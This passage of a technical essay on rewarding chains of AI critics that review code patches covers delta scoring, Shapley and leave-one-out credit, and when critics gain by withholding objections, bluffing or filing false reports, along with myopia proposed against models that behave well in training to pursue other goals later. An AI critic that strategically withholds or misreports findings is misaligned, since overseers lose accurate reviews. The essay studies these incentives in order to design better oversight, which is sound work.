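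Delta scoring also reduces the noise in B's reward. Suppose a training program compares runs in which B checks with runs in which it repeats A, using a fresh patch each time. Under accuracy-based credit, much of the variation in B's reward comes from whether A happened to be right, so measuring B's gain of 0.126 at two standard errors from zero takes about 160 runs of each kind. Delta scoring removes much of that variation without changing B's incentive, so training can detect the incentive with about 58 runs of each kind.

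Even this advantage disappears under group relative policy optimisation if every version of B's turn in the group is sampled after the same earlier turns on the same patch. Each version then starts from the same judgment, so the same score is subtracted from each, and it cancels when the program subtracts the group's average. For example, four attempts on the faulty patch might leave judgments of 0.8, 0.8, 0.941 and 0.5. After subtracting the average score, their rewards are 0.077, 0.077, 0.239 and −0.393 under either rule. The group's standard deviation is also the same under both rules, so dividing by it makes no difference. The two rules give different updates only if the earlier turns vary within the group, as they do when the program regenerates the whole chain each time.

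### Clues that only help the next critic

Suppose A notices that the patch now writes a timeout in milliseconds. This is a fault only if the code that reads the timeout expects seconds, which is as likely as milliseconds, so the judgment stays at 0.5 and A earns nothing. C then finds that the code does expect seconds. With both facts, C can move the judgment to near certainty and earn almost 0.693. If C had gone first, A would have earned that reward instead. If A loses anything by writing up a clue, it does best to leave the clue out, and C's discovery is then useless as well. Accuracy-based credit has the same flaw, whereas an undivided team reward would give A credit for helping.

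Findings like these are complements, meaning each is worth more once the other is known. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give the example of temperature and dew point. Either one alone helps little in predicting rain, but together they help a lot, because rain is likely when the two are close.

A market that publishes only a price can completely fail to combine complementary clues. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) describes a political analyst who knows whether winning or losing the Iowa caucus would get a candidate elected president, and a local who knows only whether the candidate will win the caucus. Together they know whether the candidate will become president, but separately each puts the chance at one half, so neither moves the price or learns from the other. The paper's remedy is to add a second bet, on the caucus itself.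 The local trades on that, and the analyst can then use the new price to trade on the presidency.

In code review, the equivalent would be to score intermediate claims, such as "this timeout is in milliseconds", as well as the verdict. It is hard to know which claims to score. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan show that a single well-designed bet is enough if the organiser knows what kinds of information the traders hold, but that covering every possibility can take impractically many bets. *Evidence Markets* (2026) instead lets traders submit evidence along with their probabilities, and rescales a trader's logarithmic score when their evidence raises the overall quality of the market's evidence. Evidence can then affect a trader's reward without moving the probability, provided somebody can measure that quality.

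Some training methods already reward critics for their effect on the next turn. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic for how much its critique improves another model's answer, on tasks including summarisation, mathematics and code. *RefCritic* (2025) combines a similar reward with one for the accuracy of the critic's own verdict. Under either method, A could earn some reward for the timeout clue, but only if the next model could use it.

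### Leaving a good judgment alone

A critic that checks a correct judgment and rightly leaves it unchanged earns nothing, the same as a critic that did no work. This is less of a problem when judgments are probabilities, because a critic that confirms a judgment can usually move the probability a little closer to certainty. But the gain is small when the judgment is already near certainty. At a judgment of 0.99, another check that is right 80% of the time gains 0.008 on average, under both delta scoring and accuracy-based credit. If a missed fault would be very harmful, the developer has to scale up the score to make the last check worthwhile for a critic.

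With right/wrong answers, the zero is exact, and three systems from 2026 adjust for it. Choi and colleagues trained a selection rule that decides which peer an agent should consult. They worried that an agent that was right and stayed right would get no reward, so they averaged the improvement with the new score:

½[(s_t − s_{t−1}) + s_t] = s_t − ½s_{t−1}.

*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to decide which messages each debater reads. *Learning to Adjudicate* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a "Verifier" to judge whether a product in an online shop matches a search. When three expert models disagree, the Verifier asks each of them a question, and part of its reward depends on how their answers change.

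| Answer before and after | Pure improvement | Choi and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Shu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 2a | 1 |
| Right → right | 0 | 0.5 | a | 0.3 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | −a/2 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −2a | −1 |

Here a sets the scale of the reward, which is larger in later rounds, and the column gives the main setting with three debaters.

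The best choice in a single decision depends on the gap in reward between outcomes that share a starting point. In Choi and colleagues' blend, keeping a right answer earns 1 more than breaking it, and fixing a wrong answer earns 1 more than leaving it wrong. Pure improvement and plain accuracy have the same two gaps, so the blend raises the reward for staying right without changing which choice is best. The blend may still affect what the selection rule learns, because the rule predicts rewards from rough features, such as how much two answers differ, that don't show whether the earlier answer was right.

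The other two tables do change the trade-off. In Ye and colleagues' table, the gap is 3a for protecting a right answer and 2.5a for fixing a wrong one. In Shu and colleagues' table, the gaps are 1.3 and 1. A model that can't tell whether the current answer is right will therefore pass up some changes that would raise accuracy on average. That may be sensible if breaking a correct answer is the worse mistake, but a developer should choose this trade-off deliberately.

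The measured benefits are small. Ye and colleagues' reward reached 65.17% accuracy on hard mathematics problems, against 64.33% for a plain reward of +1 or −1, with standard deviations of about 3 points. Changing the reward for cases where the answer was already right had a larger effect. When keeping a message in those cases earned nothing, instead of the same reward as cutting it, the model learned to cut messages that debaters with wrong answers needed. It kept about 9 of 18 possible messages instead of 16, and accuracy fell to 59.50%.

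In Shu and colleagues' system, the expert revisions carry a weight of 0.1 in the Verifier's reward, compared with 0.8 for a correct final label. Removing all the debate rewards, which also cover the Verifier's first judgment and the form of its questions, lowered accuracy from 83.34% to 82.67%. Letting the experts read one another's reports while revising lowered it to 81.58%. The experts' parameters stayed frozen, as did those of the debaters in the other two systems, so none of these rewards could train a critic to check more carefully or copy less.

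## When does a critic gain by holding an objection back?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a patch is faulty, and the only person who has studied it is someone the developer doesn't trust. This informant can't forge evidence, because the developer can check it, but can choose which evidence to share. Katja Grace, in *How to buy a truth from a liar*, proposes paying the informant a fixed amount each time the developer changes their mind within a set period. An informant who left the developer with the wrong conclusion would miss a payment, since the remaining evidence would change the developer's mind once more. The developer could cheat by never admitting to a change of mind, so Grace would tie the developer's stated belief to what they would do if the period ended now, such as merging the patch.

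However, the informant earns more by taking a long route to the right conclusion. *AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) reports that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano judged Grace's scheme untenable because an informant who thinks ahead would split the evidence into arbitrarily small pieces.

In the patch example, suppose one critic has three independent findings, each right 80% of the time. Two indicate a fault and one indicates the patch is sound, so together they raise the judged probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.8. The developer merges the patch unless a fault is more likely than not. The critic can report all three findings at once, or it can alternate, reporting one finding for a fault (which moves the probability to 0.8), then the finding against (0.5), then the second finding for a fault (0.8).

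| Reward rule | All at once | In three slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each change of mind | 1 | 3 |
| Size of each movement | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Delta score, if the patch is faulty | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Delta score, if it is sound | −0.916 | −0.916 |

Slicing triples the reward under the first two rules. The gain can be much larger with something like a long test log, which contains many small signs in both directions. Once the slices are small, cutting each into four roughly doubles the total movement, so the reward can grow without limit.

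If nobody else acts between a critic's turns, delta scoring against the truth gives it no reason to split an objection across them. Its total score depends only on the judgments before its first turn and after its last. But if another critic acts in between, the first critic's early report affects what that critic does, and therefore the judgment the first critic finds when it returns.

### Alice, Bob, then Alice again

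Chen and colleagues studied the smallest chain in which holding an objection back matters. Alice takes a turn, then Bob, then Alice again, and then the outcome is revealed. The logarithmic delta score determines their rewards. Each has a private finding, and both know how likely every combination of findings and outcomes is. The researchers looked for *equilibria*, meaning sets of strategies in which neither critic can gain by changing only its own strategy.

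Alice's last turn can't influence anything later, so she reports honestly, using her own finding and whatever she has inferred from Bob's report. Bob has only one turn, so he reports honestly too. The final judgment therefore reflects both findings, whatever Alice did in her first turn. Since delta rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, the two critics are dividing a fixed expected total. Alice gains exactly what Bob loses, so her only aim in her first turn is to minimize Bob's expected reward.

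Whether Alice should speak now or wait depends on how the findings are related. When two findings are independent and each is right 80% of the time, she earns 0.193 on average by speaking first and 0.126 by speaking second, so she does better to report at once.

In the timeout example, now with slightly different odds, one part of the program writes a timeout and another reads it. Each part independently uses milliseconds with probability 0.6 and seconds otherwise, and there is a fault exactly when they differ. The starting judgment of the probability of a fault is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Alice has read the part that writes the timeout and Bob has read the part that reads it. Alice's finding alone moves the judgment only to 0.4 or 0.6, but both findings together establish whether there is a fault.

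| Findings | Alice speaks first: Alice / Bob | Alice waits: Alice / Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy checks | 0.193 / 0.126 | 0.126 / 0.193 | 0.319 |
| Two halves of the timeout | 0.019 / 0.673 | 0.673 / 0.019 | 0.692 |

In the timeout case, Alice earns about 35 times as much by keeping quiet until Bob has spoken.

This works only if the odds are uneven. With even odds, Bob's finding alone would leave the judgment at 0.5, so Alice would learn nothing from his number, and he would earn nothing for explaining it in words.

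### When honesty is the only equilibrium

The noisy checks are independent *given the truth*, meaning that once you know whether the patch is faulty, learning one finding doesn't help you predict the other. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a batch of products made from good or bad materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are bad, and each customer sees only whether their own product broke.

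For findings of this kind, immediate honesty is the unique equilibrium. The proof rewrites Bob's expected reward as

H(b | x) − H(b | e),

where b is Bob's finding, x is Alice's first report, e is the truth, and H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about b. Alice can't affect the second term. She can reduce the first by making Bob's finding more predictable, and no report does that better than an honest one, because a report can't contain more information than the finding behind it.

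Lying does worse than honesty here. Suppose Alice's finding indicates a fault, but she reports 0.2 instead of 0.8, and Bob believes her. She loses 0.639 on average at her first turn and recovers 0.560 by correcting the judgment at her second. Her total is −0.079, compared with 0.193 if she reports honestly.

The two halves of the timeout are unconditionally independent, so Alice can't infer anything about one from the other unless she also knows whether there is a fault. Chen and colleagues prove that in such cases immediate honesty is never an equilibrium, as long as each finding always affects the outcome. If Bob took Alice's first report at face value, she could report 0.6 when her finding called for 0.4. This would lower her score by 0.081 at the first turn, but Bob would then move the judgment to certainty in the wrong answer, and Alice would receive an unlimited reward for correcting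 it. A rule with bounded scores would cap that reward. With or without a cap, Bob would stop believing Alice if he expected the trick.

If Alice isn't allowed to stay silent, she may gain by lying instead. Chen and colleagues worked out an example with two coins, where the claim is that both came up heads. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other, and at her first turn Alice can only report honestly or report as if hers were heads. With fair coins, there is an equilibrium in which she falsely reports heads a third of the time when her coin is tails. Her average reward is then 0.288, compared with 0.216 if she were always honest and 0.347 if she could stay silent. So a developer who made critics give a definite verdict at every turn could replace silence with false reports. Requiring evidence that others can check would prevent these false reports, but a critic could still withhold what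 it had found.

### The race to delay

Chen and colleagues left open what critics with unconditionally independent findings would do instead of being honest. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, answered this for chains with a fixed number of turns. In the Alice-Bob-Alice game, Alice reveals nothing on her first turn in every equilibrium. In longer chains, each critic waits until every critic that finishes earlier has taken its last turn. In one equilibrium, every critic reveals its finding only on its last turn.

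If critics can choose when to take part, Gao and colleagues expect them to stay silent for most of the chain. With ten turns and three critics, they would reveal nothing in the first seven. A developer who stopped the review once the judgment had settled would therefore stop it before anyone had objected, although critics who knew this rule would have a reason to speak sooner. Leaving the chain open-ended doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues show that no equilibrium then reveals all the information in a finite number of turns, because a critic due to reveal the second-to-last finding would do better to bluff and come back after the last one.

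### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner explain both patterns with a single condition. Let V(X) be the expected score of someone who sees evidence X and reports honestly. Findings A and B are *substitutes* if

V(A′, B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A, B) − V(A)

whenever A′ contains only part of the information in A. In words, B adds less when more of A is already known. The findings are *complements* if the inequality points the other way. Letting A′ be no information at all gives the figures in the table: a second noisy check adds 0.126 where the first added 0.193, while the second half of the timeout adds 0.673 where the first added 0.019.

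Chen and Waggoner distinguish weak, moderate and strong versions of the condition, which differ in what A′ may be. In the weak version, a critic reveals a finding entirely or not at all. The strong version also covers partial reports and reports blurred with random noise. This matters because a critic can report one finding immediately and hold another back. Suppose Alice and Bob have both noticed the same missing check, each also knows half of the timeout problem, and the developer scores the two faults as separate claims. Alice does best to report the missing check before Bob does and keep back her half of the timeout problem, and her review would still look prompt and useful.

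The main theorems cover any set of critics and any fixed order of turns, provided that others can work out a critic's finding from an honest report. If the findings are strict, strong substitutes ("strict" rules out ties), then in every equilibrium each critic reveals everything it knows before the next critic's first turn. If they are strict, strong complements, then in every equilibrium each critic reveals nothing until the critic that finishes before it has taken its last turn. Conversely, if findings are not strong substitutes, there is an order of turns with no equilibrium in which every critic speaks right away, and if they are not strong complements, there is an order with no equilibrium in which every critic waits.

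The proof for substitutes compares two plans. Suppose Alice holds finding A, reveals part of it now and the rest at a later turn. Let V₀ be the expected score of the judgment she finds, C what is public after her partial report, and C′ what is public just before her later turn. C′ contains C and whatever the others have revealed since. Her two turns together earn at most

[V(C) − V₀] + [V(C′, A) − V(C′)].

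If the findings are substitutes, A adds less to C′ than it would have added to C. The total is therefore less than

[V(C) − V₀] + [V(C, A) − V(C)] = V(C, A) − V₀,

which is what she would have earned by revealing everything now. Chen and Waggoner apply this argument backwards from the last turn until it covers the whole chain.

For complements the inequality reverses, and Alice wants as much information as possible to be public before she speaks. The proof needs an extra step here, because waiting helps her only if the other critics then reveal what they know. The theorem for complements therefore covers only *perfect Bayesian equilibria*, which exclude threats a critic would have no reason to carry out, such as refusing to report unless Alice goes first.

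Chen and Waggoner extend this pattern beyond prediction markets to some models of question-and-answer forums and machine-learning contests, including contests like Abernethy and Frongillo's. So a chain of models that take turns rewriting a patch could have the same problem as one that only revises a probability.

### Which objections are worth more later?

A rough guide is whether the findings are symptoms of a fault or facts that together determine whether there is one. Symptoms, such as two crash reports caused by the same bug, are substitutes under the logarithmic rule if they are independent given the truth. Facts that together determine whether there is a fault are often complements.

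The most worrying case for a reviewer is a pair of flaws that look harmless separately but are fatal together. One function might stop checking the length of its input, while another relies on that check when it copies the input into a fixed amount of memory. Suppose each flaw is present in one patch in ten, independently, and the program crashes only if both are. The starting judgment is 0.01. If Alice has found the first flaw and reports it immediately, the judgment rises to 0.1 and she expects a reward of 0.144. If she waits for Bob to report on the second function, she expects 0.230. She does better by waiting, though the gap is much smaller than in the timeout example.

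Findings can also be complements when the flaws are unrelated. Suppose the developer gives Alice one half of the patch to check and Bob the other. Each half has a one in ten chance of containing a bug, and a single bug makes the whole patch faulty, so the starting judgment is 0.19. Alice finds a bug and would earn 1.661 by proving it at once. If she waits, Bob will probably find nothing in his half and lower the judgment to 0.1, and proving the fault then earns her 2.303. There is a one in ten chance that Bob finds a bug and leaves her nothing to add, so her expected reward from waiting is 2.072.

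Under the logarithmic rule, critics that check the same part of a patch with independent errors have an incentive to speak early, but critics that check separate parts have an incentive to wait if they can speak again later. This is awkward because dividing up the code is an obvious way to stop critics from all finding the same thing.

Whether a critic gains by waiting also depends on the scoring rule. Chen and Waggoner show that findings that are independent given the truth are always strong substitutes under the logarithmic rule, but that this can fail under the Brier score when the starting judgment is confident. Suppose 10% of patches are faulty and each of two critics has a check that is right 80% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, a critic's expected reward is 0.073 for speaking first and 0.059 for speaking second. Under the Brier score, it is 0.015 for speaking first and 0.019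 for speaking second. One report of a fault raises the judged probability of a fault from 0.10 to 0.31, and a second raises it to 0.64. The Brier score rewards the second increase more. In a chain where most patches are sound and critics can return, choosing the Brier score may therefore train them to wait.

Chen and Waggoner prove that no scoring rule can make every set of findings substitutes. When a fault depends on whether two independent bits differ, and each bit is 1 with the same probability, anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the bits are complements under every proper scoring rule. The timeout is such a case. Findings are substitutes under every rule (in the moderate or strong sense) only when each one alone carries all the information the others do. For cases in between, Chen and Waggoner suggest a rule that rewards movements close to the starting judgment more heavily than movements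 further out.

### What would make critics speak up?

The simplest remedy is to give each critic one turn. Because that turn is also its last, a strictly proper rule makes honesty best whatever kind of finding the critic has. The developer must also fix the order of turns. When Chen and colleagues let Alice choose whether she or Bob would go first, with one turn each, she chose to go first with findings that were independent given the truth and second with unconditionally independent ones. With a fixed order, the main drawback is that critics can't answer rebuttals. A critic that raised a valid objection would have to rely on a later critic to defend it, and the form of debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed would be impossible.

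Developers who want critics to speak more than once can *discount* later turns. Chen and colleagues multiply the reward at turn t by δ^(t−1), where δ is between 0 and 1. Honesty then remains the unique equilibrium when findings are independent given the truth. For complements, the discount may have to be severe. In the case of the two harmless-looking flaws, Alice would rather speak at once than wait if her second turn is worth less than about 63% of its normal value. In the timeout example, it would have to be worth less than 3%.

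With a milder discount, critics may still bluff or delay, but Chen and colleagues prove that the judgment eventually approaches the one that all the findings support, as long as the findings aren't such perfect complements that neither is worth anything alone. The guaranteed pace depends on C, the sum of what each critic would earn by going first, divided by the total available. In the timeout example, C starts at 0.056. If each round of two turns is worth 10% less than the one before, the strongest guarantee the proof gives is that 55 rounds will remove about 5% of the missing information. This is a worst-case bound, so real critics might be much faster. Discounting also reduces the reward for objections that a critic could only discover late, for example by reading another critic's rebuttal. If checking takes effort, some of those late checks will no longer be worthwhile.

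Critics can't wait for one another if they submit sealed reports, without seeing each other's. But the developer then has to combine the reports. In the timeout example, each critic submits a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, and no average of those numbers gives the right answer with certainty, so somebody has to read the written findings together. If an open discussion follows and critics can earn delta rewards in it, they again have a reason to wait. Alice could submit an uninformative sealed report and reveal her half of the timeout later. To prevent this, the sealed round would have to be each critic's only rewarded turn, or at least the best-rewarded one.

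Another option is to train *myopic critics*, which ignore later turns because the training program credits each turn only with its own reward. A myopic Alice would earn 0.019 for reporting her half of the timeout and zero for saying nothing, so she reports it. Hubinger recommends myopia for his own proposal, in which one model predicts what a person will conclude and another tries to change that prediction with new arguments. He considers the need for myopia an advantage because he thinks developers will need some form of it anyway, to prevent models from behaving well in training so that they can pursue other goals after release. He also expects turn-by-turn myopia to be easier to verify than myopia over a whole conversation, since an inspector would only have to detect whether a model plans across several steps, not how far ahead it plans.

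That is a hypothesis about inspection tools, and Hubinger's proposal doesn't include an experiment. Rewarding turns separately also doesn't guarantee that the model will be myopic. A developer might train the same model on long tasks that require planning, or choose between trained versions by total reward over the whole chain, which would favour any version that had learned to hold objections back. A myopic critic would also have no reason to share a clue that only helps the next critic.

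Myopia also doesn't fix a rule that rewards any movement. The critic in the earlier example has two findings for a fault and one against. If it is rewarded for the size of the movement and considers only the present turn, it does best to report only the two findings for a fault, which move the judgment by 0.441. Reporting all three would move it by only 0.3. Hubinger expects a myopic critic in his scheme to reveal at once everything that pushes in its chosen direction, and the contrary evidence has to come in a later turn. Under delta scoring against the truth, a myopic critic has a reason to report all three findings.

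A rule is *strategy-proof* if honest reporting is best for each critic whatever the others do. Giving each critic one turn in a fixed order comes close to this, but if critics can return for another turn, changing the scoring rule can't make the process strategy-proof. An undivided team reward also helps, though it falls short of strategy-proofness. Alice and Bob both receive the final score, so Alice gains nothing by leaving Bob less to contribute. If there is any chance that the judge will end the review early, she does better to report immediately. However, a team reward makes training noisier.

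### Do people and models actually wait?

There is some evidence that people behave as Chen and colleagues predicted. Gao and colleagues describe a 2010 laboratory experiment in which Jian and Sami gave participants findings of either kind and had them trade under a market scoring rule. The participants behaved as predicted when the order of turns was fixed and everyone knew it.

It isn't yet known whether a language model critic trained under delta scoring learns to save an objection for a later turn, and the experiments discussed so far don't test this. He et al. found that groups of models overlook facts that only one member has, even without any reward for silence. A critic may also keep quiet because false alarms are penalized. A reader can't distinguish either case from strategic withholding using the transcript alone.

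A direct test would train two critics on the timeout game twice, once crediting each turn only with its own reward and once also crediting Alice's first turn with what she earned at her second. If she learned to keep quiet only in the second version, the added credit would be the cause. A handful of runs should reveal the difference, because waiting is worth 0.654 more than speaking and the rewards vary little from one patch to the next. With two noisy checks, speaking first is worth only 0.066 more than waiting, and detecting that at two standard errors from zero would take about 490 runs of each kind. In these two examples, a critic would therefore learn to wait much faster than it would learn to speak first.

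## Can Shapley shares credit critics fairly when their order matters?

Under delta scoring, Alice received 35 times as much reward for her half of the timeout problem when she spoke after Bob as when she spoke before him. A developer could remove her reason to wait by giving her the same reward in either position. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does this by averaging a critic's marginal contribution over every order in which the critics could have joined.

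Let N be the set of all n critics, and let v(S) be the result that a subset S of them would achieve without the others. Critic i's share is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every subset S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of critics in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

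In the timeout example, either half of the problem is worth 0.019 alone, and the two together are worth 0.692. Alice's share is the average of what her half adds when it comes first, 0.019, and when it comes second, 0.673. She therefore gets 0.346 whether she speaks first or last. The rule also rewards clues. In the version with even odds, the critic whose milliseconds clue earned nothing under delta scoring gets half of 0.693.

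Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, list four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- *Symmetry*: two critics that contribute equally to every subset of the others get equal shares.
- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole group's result (minus the result of an empty group, if that isn't zero).
- *Null player*: a critic that adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
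- *Linearity*: if the developer adds two results together, such as the scores for two separate bugs, each critic's shares add together too.

These axioms determine how to divide the results v(S), but not what those results are. The chain ran once, with every critic present, and B read A's turn before writing its own, so someone has to decide what B would have contributed without A.

### Two answers for one patch

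v(S) is the score of the judgment that would result if only the critics in S took part, minus the score of the starting judgment of 0.5. One way to find it is to delete the absent critics' text from the finished transcript and judge what remains. For the faulty patch, A's finding and C's finding are each worth 0.470 alone and 0.633 together. B's text still contains A's finding after A's turn is deleted, so it is also worth 0.470 alone.

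Another way is to rerun the chain without the absent critics, so that B has nothing to repeat if it has no finding of its own.

| Critic | Delta scoring | Shapley, text deleted | Leave-one-out, text deleted | Shapley, chain re-run | Leave-one-out, chain re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first finding | 0.470 | 0.184 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.163 |
| B, restates A | 0 | 0.184 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, second finding | 0.163 | 0.265 | 0.163 | 0.316 | 0.163 |

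With deleted text, A adds 0.470 in the two orders where it joins first, 0.163 in the order C, A, B, and nothing in the three orders where B joins before it. Its average over the six orders is 0.184. A and B are interchangeable in this calculation, so symmetry requires equal shares for them, even though A found the fault and B repeated it. With re-runs, B is a null player and gets nothing, while A and C split the 0.633 equally.

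### Leave-one-out credit

The table's leave-one-out columns use a cheaper relative of the Shapley value, which takes only the contribution a critic makes when it joins last:

v(N) − v(N without i).

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call this kind of credit a *difference reward*. Zhang describes it as comparing the actual outcome with the outcome if a default had replaced the agent's action. If the agent can't affect the second outcome, which is subtracted from the first, anything that raises its own reward also raises the team's. The agent therefore has the same incentive as under a team reward, usually with less noise.

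*COMA*, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, replaces the default with an average over everything the agent might have done. Foerster and colleagues published it in 2018. The credit for agent i is

Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′) Q(s, u with i's action changed to u′),

where s is the situation, u is the list of all the agents' actions, π_i(u′) is the probability that agent i would choose u′, and Q is a trained predictor of the team's reward. The sum covers all of i's possible actions. In an oversight chain an action is an entire written turn, so a developer can only sample alternatives, not list them. COMA also holds the other agents' actions fixed, whereas later critics in a chain would respond to a different turn.

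Leave-one-out credit also has trouble with sequences. Deleting A's text but keeping B's turn gives A no reward for finding the fault, because B's turn preserves the finding. The subtracted result then depends on what A wrote, so the usual argument about incentives fails, and a later critic can eliminate A's reward by repeating A's finding. Re-running the chain without A restores A's reward to 0.163.

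Leave-one-out credits also don't add up to the group's result. Their total is too low for substitutes and too high for complements. Alice and Bob would each earn 0.673 for the timeout, or 1.346 together, but the complete answer is worth 0.692. The excess matters only when the rewards are real money.

When critics are substitutes, each contributes most if it joins first and least if it joins last, so its Shapley share lies between those two amounts. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) uses this kind of diminishing return to bound the gap between a critic's marginal contribution and its Shapley share. A developer can therefore find out how far leave-one-out credit might be from the Shapley share with one extra run per critic, in which that critic works alone.

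### Deleting, re-running and resampling

Deleting A's text measures what A's words add for a reader who has everyone else's. Removing A and re-running the later turns measures what the chain would have done without A. A developer can also *resample* A's turn (have A write it again) and re-run everything after it, which measures whether the original turn was better than what A usually writes at that point.

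Suppose A finds the fault half the time and otherwise leaves the judgment at 0.5, while C always makes its own finding. The final result is 0.633 when A finds the fault and 0.470 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.551. Resampling gives A a credit of 0.081 for finding the fault and −0.081 for missing it. If A never missed, its credit would always be zero. That's fine for training, since A has nothing left to learn here, but a vendor paid according to this credit would earn nothing for a critic that is always right.

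Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, compare removing an agent with resampling its message. They prove that removal shifts the credit of every alternative message at a given turn by the same amount, and that extra runs don't shrink the shift. The shift arises because later agents read an empty turn, which they would almost never see in a real run. It doesn't change which of A's possible turns looks best, and it cancels when a training program compares several versions of A's turn and subtracts their average. The choice between removal and resampling therefore matters mainly for comparing A with C.

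Both methods require restoring the chain's earlier state accurately before re-running it. If A ran the tests and changed some files, the developer must restore the files as well as the conversation. Chen, Sun and colleagues show that re-running gives unbiased credit when the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or when the program redraws any missing random part from its proper distribution. Credit is not guaranteed to be unbiased if the program neither records nor redraws some hidden state. Zhang notes that feeding the same text back into a model can give slightly different results from resuming its saved internal state, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure that noise.

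To compute Shapley shares, we must also decide what replaces an absent critic. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, use a baseline, which may be either an agent that does nothing or a weaker model. If A raises the judgment on a faulty patch from 0.5 to 0.8, it earns 0.470 when the baseline is silence, but only 0.288 when the baseline is a weaker critic that would have raised the judgment to 0.6. Specialists look very valuable against a weak baseline, while a strong one can hide what they contribute.

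### What existing methods measure

C3, the method from *The Trace Is the State*, draws several alternative messages for one turn, runs the chain to the end a few times from each, and scores each by subtracting the others' average result from its own. That average leaves out a message, not an agent. The paper compares C3's rankings of alternatives with a reference that used 16 continuations per alternative. With four continuations per alternative on a two-agent chain, C3's rank correlation with the reference was 0.69. Two such references correlated with each other at 0.73, so there was little room to do better. A predictor trained on the same runs reached only 0.29.

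*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, applies the same idea to one agent working over many steps. Its method, PROVER, has a language model compare successful and failed runs and pick out a short segment that may have determined the outcome. It then starts eight fresh runs from just before the segment and eight from just after. If the runs from the later point succeed more often, the steps in the segment receive the difference in success rate as a bonus. The language model only chooses which segment to test, so an unfounded judgment does less harm.

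With only eight runs on each side, a useless segment will look helpful about 40% of the time if half the runs succeed from either point. PROVER gives no matching penalty when a segment looks harmful. The choice of segment seems to matter. On a search task, the difference was positive for 19.5% of randomly chosen segments and for 58.5% to 72.4% of those that language models chose.

SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), has "Shapley" in its full name but uses leave-one-out credit. A planner splits a question into subtasks for workers that search the web or run code, with one set of weights playing every role. The paper gives the full Shapley formula and then defines a worker's credit as

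R(full run) − R(run with that worker masked),

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Masking hides the worker's output but keeps the other workers' turns. Zhang's survey describes SHARP as sampling coalitions, which doesn't match this formula. The planner earns a scaled average of its workers' positive credits, and everyone also receives the team reward at the same weight as the individual credit, plus a small reward for valid tool use.

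In one example, a worker looked up what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931 and found 92%. With that worker masked, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker had earned its credit. In another, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet. Without it, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", and the paper classes the worker as harmful. The answer key evidently named a party, so the score was wrong, and no formula for dividing the score can correct that.

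SHARP averaged 32.56 across four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the best system that used only a shared reward. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% is larger because it compares SHARP with the average of four multi-agent systems, one of them untrained. On the MuSiQue benchmark, accuracy rose from 47.00% to 50.76%, a gain of about seven or eight questions on a 200-question test. Crediting only the planner gave 47.60%, and crediting only the workers gave 48.00%. Even after training, masking a worker helped or hurt the final answer in only about 17% of cases, and the worker's credit was zero in the other 83%.

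Two other methods remove parts of a run. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair in which one agent thinks and the next solves, and compares their joint result with the result after removing one of them. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for the separate utterances of one speaker in a dialogue. It rebuilds the conversation from a subset of those utterances and the partner's replies to them, then generates a new continuation. The replies it keeps are not regenerated, so they can still carry information from a deleted utterance.

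### Asking a language model for the answer

The option that takes the least compute is to have a model read the transcript and estimate what each agent contributed. Zhang describes one such system, LLM-MCA, which converts a language model's assessment of each agent over the full interaction into a numerical reward.

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) uses Shapley values only when agents answer without communicating. When agents communicate, Shapley values would require running a new team to get new outputs for every subset of agents, so a language model assigns credit instead. It reads the message log and can detect which agents changed their answers. The system hides the scores from the agents so that they can't game them during a conversation, but training on the scores would still reward whatever the language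 model rates highly.

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents estimate their own contributions and negotiate payments. One example has two agents in a locked room. One must pull a lever, losing 1, so that the other can leave and gain 10. The joint gain is 9 and neither can achieve anything alone, so each agent's Shapley share is 4.5. But the formula the agents later use to settle the payments has the same marginal contribution in every term of the Shapley sum, namely the full result minus the result without the agent. The weights add up to 1, so the formula reduces to leave-one-out credit. In the locked room, each agent could then claim all 9.

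A model's estimate may still be useful, for example to choose which turns to re-run, as in PROVER. Zhang treats such estimates as proxies until someone checks them against actual interventions.

### How many extra runs?

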